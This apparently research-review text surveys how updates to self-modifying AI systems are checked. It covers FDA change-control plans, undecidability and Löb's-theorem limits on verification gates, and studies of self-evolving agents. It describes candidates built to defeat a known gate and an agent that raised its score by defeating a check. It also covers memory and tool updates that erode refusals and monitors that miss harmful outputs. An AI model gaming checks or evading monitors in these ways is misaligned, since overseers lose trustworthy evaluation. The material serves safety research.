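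The lack of a limit on total error matters because one item in a plan, such as retraining on new data, can cover many updates, each with its own 5% error level. The FDA also allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test if the cause of the failure turns out to be unrelated to the plan. A bad candidate that gets two independent 5% chances of passing has almost a 10% chance overall, so the outcome depends partly on how strictly the manufacturer investigates failures.

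The law limits how far bio-creep can spread between products. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application. When it reviews that application, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to re-examine changes already made under the plan. The guidance sets no schedule for the full expert reviews that Feng and colleagues suggest.

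### Updates in practice

Change control plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. By June 2026 the total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,500. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI, describes these devices as generally locked after authorisation.

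One of the few documented updates made under a plan was to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the developer, IMVARIA, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version detected 34 of the 83 and the second detected 37. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

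The plan allowed sensitivity and specificity to fall by up to 10 percentage points each. The new version passed easily, since the 95% confidence intervals ruled out losses of more than 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 points in specificity. The gains were small enough to be due to chance, so the data did not show that the new version was better than the old one.

IMVARIA based the margin on the lower confidence limit of the first version's performance. A smaller original study would have had a wider confidence interval, and the margin would have allowed a larger loss of performance. But the size of the study does not determine how much loss patients can safely tolerate.

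A fixed minimum provided stronger protection. Like the original, the new version had to show a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. To meet the sensitivity requirement at the 5% level, it had to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than the first version did. A fixed minimum also stays the same when the current version gets worse, so small losses can't add up to performance below it. In a much larger study, however, a device with a true sensitivity only slightly above 30% could pass.

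The developer trained neither version on the 300 test patients and probably learned little from reusing their data once. Testing many later versions on the same data would risk overfitting.

Monitoring after release may miss a slow decline. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because it isn't a reportable event. Changes in the patient population make the decline harder still to measure. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a study by FDA scientists, separate the two effects by running the old model on the new test data. "Learning" is the new model's score minus the old model's on the new data. "Potential" is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. The change that a manufacturer would normally report is therefore

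new score − old score = learning − potential.

If a device's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the old model also scores 0.8 on the new data, learning is zero and the score rose only because the new patients were easier to diagnose. A third measure, "retention", averages the new model's scores on earlier test sets, giving more weight to recent ones.

Burgon and colleagues tried these measures on chest X-ray models that went through four updates as the mix of patients changed. In one experiment, the updates changed only the model's last layer. Performance fell while retention stayed fairly stable, so the model had failed to adapt to the new patients but had not forgotten the old ones. The measures help explain a change in performance, but they come with no threshold for accepting an update. The learning measure also compares each model only with its immediate predecessor. With 300 test patients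 per update, a loss of 0.5 points would be far too small to distinguish from chance, so a manufacturer would also need to run much older versions on current data to detect bio-creep.

Some manufacturers may use language models to judge which updates are better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how a manufacturer should evaluate a machine that supervises another, but doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen by an AI judge would need.

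## Gates that must judge a program from its code

Tests on patients, photographs or programming tasks give a gate evidence only about cases like those tested. If the candidate is a program, its code determines what it will do in every case, so a gate could try to judge it by analysing the code. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no automatic procedure can predict the behaviour of every program. Several papers apply this result to self-improvement and AI safety. Their theorems concern the worst program anyone could submit, and a cautious gate can usually avoid harm by rejecting some good updates.

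### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the incumbent and the candidate as programs. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0, including when it never stops. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the incumbent. The gate reads both programs and must always stop with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. With "improvement" in place of "safe", a sound and complete gate would have δ = 0 and TPR = 1 for every pair of programs.

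Suppose that such a gate exists, and let the incumbent be a program that outputs 0. A proposer can then write this candidate, q:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

The gate always stops, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Therefore, no such gate can be both sound and complete.

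For step 1, q needs access to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. Given any mechanical rule for turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the program the rule makes from it. Here the rule turns a program e into one that runs the gate on e and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code.

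The two failures have very different consequences. If the gate rejects q, the system loses one improvement. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting every program or complete by accepting every program.

The theorem doesn't even rule out endless improvement without errors. Suppose a program's score is the number it outputs, and the first incumbent outputs 0. Suppose also that the gate accepts a candidate only if it consists of the single instruction "output n", with n larger than the incumbent's number. This gate would never make a false acceptance and could accept improvements forever, so it would meet both of Scrivens's dual conditions. It would not be complete, because it would reject every program that calculated a larger number in some other way.

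### What the construction adds to Rice's theorem

Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property of input–output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property, so Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem also covers "never outputs a forbidden command", but not properties of the code itself or its running time. A gate can easily decide, for example, whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines, or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input.

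Moser and colleagues consider the explicit candidate an addition because it resembles a proposer that designs its updates around a known gate. One standard proof of Rice's theorem already builds the same kind of program, so the mathematics is not new, but their theorem about search goes further.

A searcher receives the proposer's code and must return one improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains one. The proposer can make the searcher fail by listing a program q first and filling every other place with copies of the incumbent. Program q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, it has chosen a program that scores 0. If it returns anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover this task, because the searcher only needs to find one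 improvement, not judge every candidate, and can read the code that generates the list.

### Randomised and hidden gates

Letting the gate flip coins doesn't remove the limit. Suppose such a gate always stops and, for every pair of programs, gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. It can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on each pair, so a deterministic program can try them all and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. If that program accepted whenever the probability was at least 1/2, it would be a perfect deterministic gate, which can't exist.

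The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 1/3. If a gate accepted every improvement with probability at least 10% and every other candidate with probability at most 1%, a cut-off of 5% would separate them perfectly. So no randomised gate can guarantee even this modest gap for every program.

That result concerns the probability of accepting each individual program, while δ and TPR in the earlier cases are averages over the updates a proposer submits. A gate could have a δ of 0.01% on those updates and still always accept one particular unsafe program. The practical risk depends on whether the proposer can find that program.

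Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a program that defeats the gate, though one still exists, because a proposer that doesn't know the code can't copy it into a candidate. But the proposer can learn about the gate from earlier verdicts, reviewers' comments or direct queries. If it builds a model that correctly predicts the gate's verdict on q, q can run the model instead of the gate, and the proof works as before. This is another reason to limit how much a gate reveals, besides the overfitting that Dwork and colleagues studied.

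A gate that remembers earlier cases can also be defeated, because for any fixed state of its memory it is an ordinary gate, and some candidate program defeats it. The argument also covers a pipeline of several agents, since one larger program can simulate them all. It doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, which Moser and colleagues don't model as a computable procedure, so it leaves open whether people would do better.

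### Time limits and drift

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by changing the score. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The proposer may submit a fixed number of candidates and has limited time to generate each one. The gate runs every candidate for up to T steps and returns the first one whose timed score beats the incumbent's. The procedure always stops, returns only candidates that improve the timed score, and never misses such an improvement if all the candidates arrive in time. Moser and colleagues checked this theorem and the two impossibility theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language.

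The candidate that runs the gate can no longer defeat it. The gate spends up to T steps on each candidate, so its whole procedure takes more than T steps, and a candidate that ran it would exceed the limit and score 0. The gate can calculate new limits for each incumbent, as long as it sets them before testing begins.

The guarantee covers only the timed score, and the true score can fall while the timed score rises. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly to finish any of them within the time limit. Each update then makes the program fast on one task but makes it fail another that it used to solve slowly.

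| Accepted updates | Solved in time (timed score) | Solved late | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Over five accepted updates, the timed score rises from 0 to 5 and the true score falls from 10 to 5. The gate makes no mistakes by its own measure, and none of these programs refers to the gate or to itself.

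The remedy for bio-creep is to compare each candidate with every approved version. That wouldn't help here, because each new version has the best timed score so far. A test with a longer time limit would show the fall from 10 to 9 after the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend running such tests from time to time, but they leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the testing schedule.

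The decline in this example can't go much further. Any task that the program solves in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can't fall below the timed one. Each update of this kind narrows the gap between the two scores by at least 2. The gap can't exceed 10 on ten tasks, so there can be at most five such updates.

A timed test for safety offers no similar protection. If a program does harm only after T steps, a test that ends at step T will count it as safe. The test then overstates the program's safety, and nothing limits how much harm the program could do afterwards.

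### Gates that demand a proof

A gate can also require the proposer to supply a formal proof that the candidate is an improvement. The search for such a proof may never end, but the gate can check a supplied proof in finite time. If the axioms are true and each step of the proof is valid, the gate never falsely accepts a candidate.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this principle in the design of the Gödel machine, after which SGM is named. One part of the machine's initial program acts in the world, and another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would give higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may change any part of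 the program, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that the rewrite is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal. That optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

Some of these proofs could be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only needs to show that the change saves more time than it takes to make. It doesn't have to calculate its expected utility over its lifetime.

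Other proofs could take far too long to find. The searcher tries small programs that generate proofs, and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. If the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, a particular program of ten instructions has a probability of 1 in 64¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. The guarantee then allows the search to take on the order of 10¹⁸ times as long as running that program directly. The machine could improve its searcher, but only after finding a proof that justified the improvement.

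A proof about the outside world also depends on assumptions about that world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof-based agent must assume prior probabilities for different environments, and that the choice of these priors is arbitrary. The agent's proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. Proofs are better suited to questions about code, such as whether a new version of a program ever writes to a protected file.

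### True improvements without proofs

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and Moser and colleagues show that any sound proof gate misses infinitely many. Let the candidate be a program that immediately outputs 1. It improves on an incumbent p exactly when p never outputs 1. If the gate's axioms could prove every improvement of this kind, a computer could find out whether a given program p ever outputs 1 by alternately running p for a few steps and listing a few more proofs until it had an answer. That would solve a version of the halting problem, which no program can solve. If only finitely many of these improvements lacked proofs, a programmer could list them by hand and the method would still work, so infinitely many must lack proofs.

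This argument depends on the developer not knowing the incumbent's score. If the developer knows that the incumbent scores 0, every true improvement has a proof, namely a record of the candidate running and outputting 1.

Safety is harder to prove because it usually means that something never happens. Consider a program that checks every possible proof from the gate's axioms in turn and does harm only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless. But a proof that it is harmless would prove that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. The gate therefore can't prove that this safe program is harmless, and must reject it.

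A developer would lose nothing useful by rejecting this program, since a program that does nothing is just as safe and is easy to verify. The theorem shows that some safe programs cannot be proved safe, but not that any of them are useful.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A different problem arises when an update changes the system that checks the proofs. Suppose an agent is considering a more capable successor that will base its own decisions on proofs. The agent can't predict each of the successor's decisions, because doing so would require the same ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent instead needs a general argument, for example that the successor acts only on statements it can prove and that those statements are true.

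The second half of that argument runs into Löb's theorem. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. The theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Let T* be T plus the assumption that φ is false. T* can then prove that T doesn't prove φ. But T* is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ, so T* has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

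*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how this blocks self-modification. The paper's agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise.

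Now let the suggestion be to install a successor with the same design, whose proofs use a system T′. To approve it, the agent would reason as follows:

1. The successor will take either its fallback or an action that T′ proves is at least as good.
2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But if T′ and T are the same system, then by Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 only if it already proves that every available action is at least as good as the fallback. That claim is normally false, so a sound T can't prove it, and the agent can't use this argument to approve even a successor with its own design.

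Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. The agent can complete the argument if its own system is stronger than its successor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each later system Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, but each successor would still need a weaker system than the last, until the agent reached T₀.

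Adding an axiom that T's own proofs are always true would make T inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the gate could accept any update.

Fallenstein and Soares describe this danger informally as the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave everything unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a valid argument that a later version will, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and none ever presses the button. An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids this mistake because it can't prove that its future reasoning is reliable, so it presses the button now.

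A protected verifier like SGM's can avoid the obstacle if each proof only has to show that the candidate behaves safely while in use, and if that behaviour doesn't depend on proofs in T. A developer who trusts T can then let the gate accept any number of updates without T having to prove its own reliability. However, the gate itself can't improve. A full Gödel machine can't avoid the obstacle this way, because its proofs must cover all its future rewrites and the searcher that will choose them.

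### Ways round the obstacle

The result most useful for safety restricts the kind of statement that the agent has to trust. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one can prove that the next is reliable about statements of the form "for every k, this holds", where a computer can check each case. "For every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t" has this form if the environment is computable. Because the sequence is infinite, an agent could justify an unlimited number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also extend the method to discounted sums of future rewards, if the agent can calculate the quantities involved exactly.

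The method doesn't cover a goal such as "someone eventually presses the button", since no finite wait can prove it false. It also can't extend to every statement. Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of systems in which each proves that the next is completely sound. Every system in such a series must be wrong about the ordinary whole numbers. For example, it might prove that someone presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at any step one could count to.

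A single step of trust from a stronger system to a weaker one can work in real software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the principle "if this is provable, then it is true" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists. This is a kind of infinite set that the standard axioms can't prove exists, so anyone who trusts the step has to accept the assumption without proof.

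Probabilistic reasoning offers another route, because Löb's theorem concerns proof and doesn't hold for probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, and assumes that utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

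In that result, the agent chooses its entire plan in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later version that reasons for itself. Demski and colleagues also prove a result for agents that choose one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices are already well coordinated, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". An agent that has no reason to change itself would keep a harmful goal as reliably as a good one. Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had almost the same paradox.

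Other proposals change the logic or limit the successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and presents two alternatives that avoid Löb's argument. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces "provable" with a notion of what an agent may assert. For self-modification, it suggests a successor that may think but not act, which could mean letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its code.

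*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a procedure that estimates whether statements are true and revises its estimates when it receives new arguments. Such a procedure might be able to trust itself because its conclusions are provisional, but this remains a conjecture. A gate that used such estimates would also lose the certainty that made proofs attractive.

MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, and presents this work as a model of how an agent could reason about a more capable successor. The obstacle therefore matters most for a design in which an agent must prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, and much less for a developer who uses a proof checker to verify particular properties of particular programs.

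### Complexity and compliance

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a limit that applies even to single interactions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

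In Hasan's model, x records one interaction, consisting of an input, the AI's output and a safety policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem states that, for any sound formal system T, there is some length beyond which T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose T proves a statement of the form K(x) > n for n = 20,000. A program can list all the proofs in T, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form for n = 20,000, and output the x in that statement. If the description of T and the search procedure take 10,000 bits, and writing down n takes another 30, the program is 10,030 bits long, so K(x) is at most 10,030. But T is sound, so K(x) must also be greater than 20,000, which is a contradiction.

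The theorem holds because T can't prove that a particular string has no short description. The argument doesn't use safety. It would also work if P(x) meant "x contains at least one zero", or if P were removed, which would leave Chaitin's original result.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a gate can certify that an interaction complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car's chosen speed must not exceed 50 km/h, and each interaction's record contains a noisy camera image of a million bits and the chosen speed. The record is extremely complex, but the gate only has to read the speed, so it can certify every compliant record, however complex the image is. The example also satisfies Hasan's assumption that a fixed fraction of all possible records complies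 with the policy.

If a computer can always check whether a recorded interaction complies, the record of that check can serve as a proof. If no computer can always check this, some compliant interactions will lack proofs. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, so an infinite collection of unprovable cases must include very complex ones. But these cases lack proofs because the policy is undecidable, not because they are complex.

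Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each interaction. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his conclusion. By his definition, a verifier certifies an interaction when T contains a proof that it complies, so if no such proof existed, there would be nothing to attach.

### Restricting what the proposer may submit

The undecidability results all apply to gates that must judge every possible program, but a developer can limit which programs a proposer may submit. A neural network of fixed size, for example, performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so a computer can in principle settle any question about its outputs on a finite set of inputs. But checking the cases one by one can take too much computation, since a network with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations. Practical methods have to cover many cases with one calculation, as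 the certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for sets of parameters.

An agent that runs code and calls tools can continue indefinitely unless the developer limits its steps. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can calculate such an agent's expected score exactly if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of turns, and a limit on computation in each turn. The gate must also be able to calculate the environment's probabilities and rewards as exact fractions. Even then, 20 turns with ten possible observations per turn produce up to 10²⁰ histories.

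If rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, the gate may be unable to determine whether two scores are equal, because however precisely it calculates them, they could still differ by a smaller amount. It can still accept a candidate once the calculations show a gain above a fixed margin.

Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Many useful facts about such a machine may be provable even though no procedure works for all programs.

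When a gate can't reach a verdict within its limits, it can reject the candidate and let the proposer submit a version that is easier to check. This keeps δ at zero for any property that the gate verifies correctly, but it lowers TPR by an amount that depends on how many useful updates the proposer can write in a checkable form. Developers would have to measure that for each kind of system.

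## Agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code

Most self-modifying agents today rely on tests instead of proofs, and they change only their harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and code around a fixed model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls this self-evolution and reserves "self-improvement" for gains that a comparison has established. These comparisons usually measure task success, but several groups have recently measured how safety changes as updates accumulate.

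### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It begins with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of modified versions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
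3. The resulting agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Step 4 is a very weak gate because it deliberately doesn't require a new agent to beat its parent. The best agent's lineage includes two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a variant of the system that always built on its latest working version made less progress.

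After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of that difference could be because the search selected agents that scored well by luck. Much of the gain seems real, though, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without using Polyglot tasks in its development.

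The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour. But in a side experiment on reducing hallucinations, one agent raised its score by defeating a check.

The agents could rewrite their own code but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates modifications, but its main experiments still fix how parents are chosen. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve too, and promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against independent correct answers. That check plays the same role as SGM's protected verifier.

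### Safety over successive updates

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software tasks. In another, a system spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps it used to solve programming problems. The researchers then asked both for harmful code. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026) let agents build memories only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful instructions. The table shows some of the results.

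| Source | Model | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory, 3 rounds | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Workflow, 20 rounds | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Memory of web tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Memory of web tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
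| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Memory of household tasks | Harmful requests carried out | 24.5% | 36.4% |

Zhao and colleagues found increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points across all seven models and all three benchmarks. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests with its memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The memories recorded how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more likely to act when they should have refused. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused more harmless requests.

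None of these loops tested safety before keeping a change, so the figures don't measure how well a safety gate works. They do suggest that a proposer rewarded only for task success can produce many unsafe updates, so a developer can't assume that the share of unsafe proposals is small. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports that safety declined after changes to models, memory, tools and workflows alike. According to the survey, it is an open question whether a loop without any human input can preserve a safety property at all.

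The decline can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues trained two models on tasks the models had set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. But a customer-service agent that learned from its memory stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then collapsed without warning at round 60. It had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, helped only partly. For the coding agent in the table, it raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

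*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying agents with copies that couldn't change themselves, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. They also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. This contrast is exaggerated because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the modified agent failed and its copy didn't. Across all task versions tried during the search, the modified agents failed in 32% of attempts and the copies in 24%. This comparison is fairer, although these attempts still came from a search for tasks that only the modified agent would fail.

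Changes to tools and skills caused the most trouble. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to. A monitor that read Kimi's reasoning blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. As a gate on outputs, it had a false acceptance rate of 29% and a true acceptance rate of 90%. The monitor missed more harmful outputs when the flaw was inside a tool, because the reasoning could then look harmless.

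The danger also depends on what the agent encounters. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and update methods, and all of them saved some unsafe skills. Only 15 of the combinations caused harm in a new session, because a saved skill has no effect until the agent retrieves and uses it. When the agents practised on benign material instead of malicious material, the average rate of later harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

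### When an accepted update stops being safe

An update that a gate correctly approves can still make the system unsafe later. Suppose an agent checks for permission before every action. An update saves time by storing the result and checking again only when the local permission record changes. The new version passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone can withdraw without changing the local record, so the agent keeps acting on permissions after they have been withdrawn.

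In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise programs like this for four rounds, with full testing, and then introduced a new kind of permission. Of 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, while the original programs still worked correctly.

These failures were easy to repair, but the selection rule could keep them in use. In 48 runs with search software partly taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine, selecting programs by old test scores kept an unsafe program running in 22, even though the archive in each of those runs contained a correct alternative. Refreshing the scores removed all 22 failures on the main tests, but 3 of the 48 final programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

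Rejecting updates isn't always safe either. A gate that rejects every candidate normally keeps the incumbent, which doesn't help if the incumbent has failed. In one experiment, two models were given 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases the gate rejected the incumbent and both proposed repairs. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left the agent unsafe, while returning to the original program made it safe.

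A developer therefore needs a fallback that passes the current tests, or a rule that pauses the agent when nothing passes. In a separate experiment, agents with a tested fallback still cut their running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding the cost of testing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise calls for a safety check both when the agent makes an update and when it reuses the result.

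### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Two harmless updates can also combine into a harmful one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lets authorised people use any bank account on its list. One update adds Bob to the authorised people, and another adds a bank account to the list. Bob can use that account only after both updates.

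To isolate such failures, the researchers ran the same request on an agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a pair of updates only if the agent was safe with neither and remained safe and able to do its task with each one alone. The failure then had to appear with both updates, and the record of the run had to show that their combination caused it. They also tested triples in which every single update and every pair was safe. The updates came from established methods for improving agents, with no attacker involved, and every agent used Qwen3-32B.

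| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Unsafe together | Triples tested | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14%) | 138 | 15 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) | Too few | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in real systems. All the AgentDojo pairs, for example, shared one tool update and used variants of a single request about calculating a refund, so the 22 failures are closely related. But the experiment shows that such failures occur without anyone trying to cause them.

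A gate that tests each update separately against the original agent can't detect these failures. Its δ could be zero for single updates, and the updates it accepts could still combine into an unsafe system. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten accepted updates to each of memory, prompts and tools form 300 pairs and 1,000 triples across the three components. Even at the lowest rates in the table, about five pairs and five triples would be unsafe.

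Whether an update is safe can therefore depend on which updates the gate has already accepted. Either update in Bob's case is safe if accepted first but unsafe if accepted second. For a lifetime error budget to limit the real risk, δₙ must be the probability of accepting update n when the whole resulting system would be unsafe.

Testing the complete new harness against the complete old one comes closer to this. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changes one component at a time, runs both harnesses on the same tasks, and rejects any change that makes safety, usefulness or reliability worse. Together with further training of the model, this raised the refusal rate of Qwen3.5-4B on harmful requests from 29% to 84%. But a test of the whole harness covers only the interactions that its tasks trigger, so both updates will pass if no test includes a request from Bob.

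The monitor proposed in *Compositional Safety Failures* does part of the checking at runtime. It keeps a map of components that might interact. When an update arrives, the system proposes new interactions with related components, and a language model filters out the implausible ones. While the agent runs, the monitor tracks which components are active. When all the components in a mapped group are active, the monitor checks the agent's action before it takes effect.

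This reduced the number of unsafe pairs from 43 to 3. Checking every action left 1, while a method that retested the whole harness left 12. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added about 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 80 to 140 seconds for checking them all. The monitor can miss any interaction that isn't on its map. Its checker also used each benchmark's definition of a safety violation, and developers will rarely have such a clear definition in real use.

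### A ceiling that comes from the validation rule

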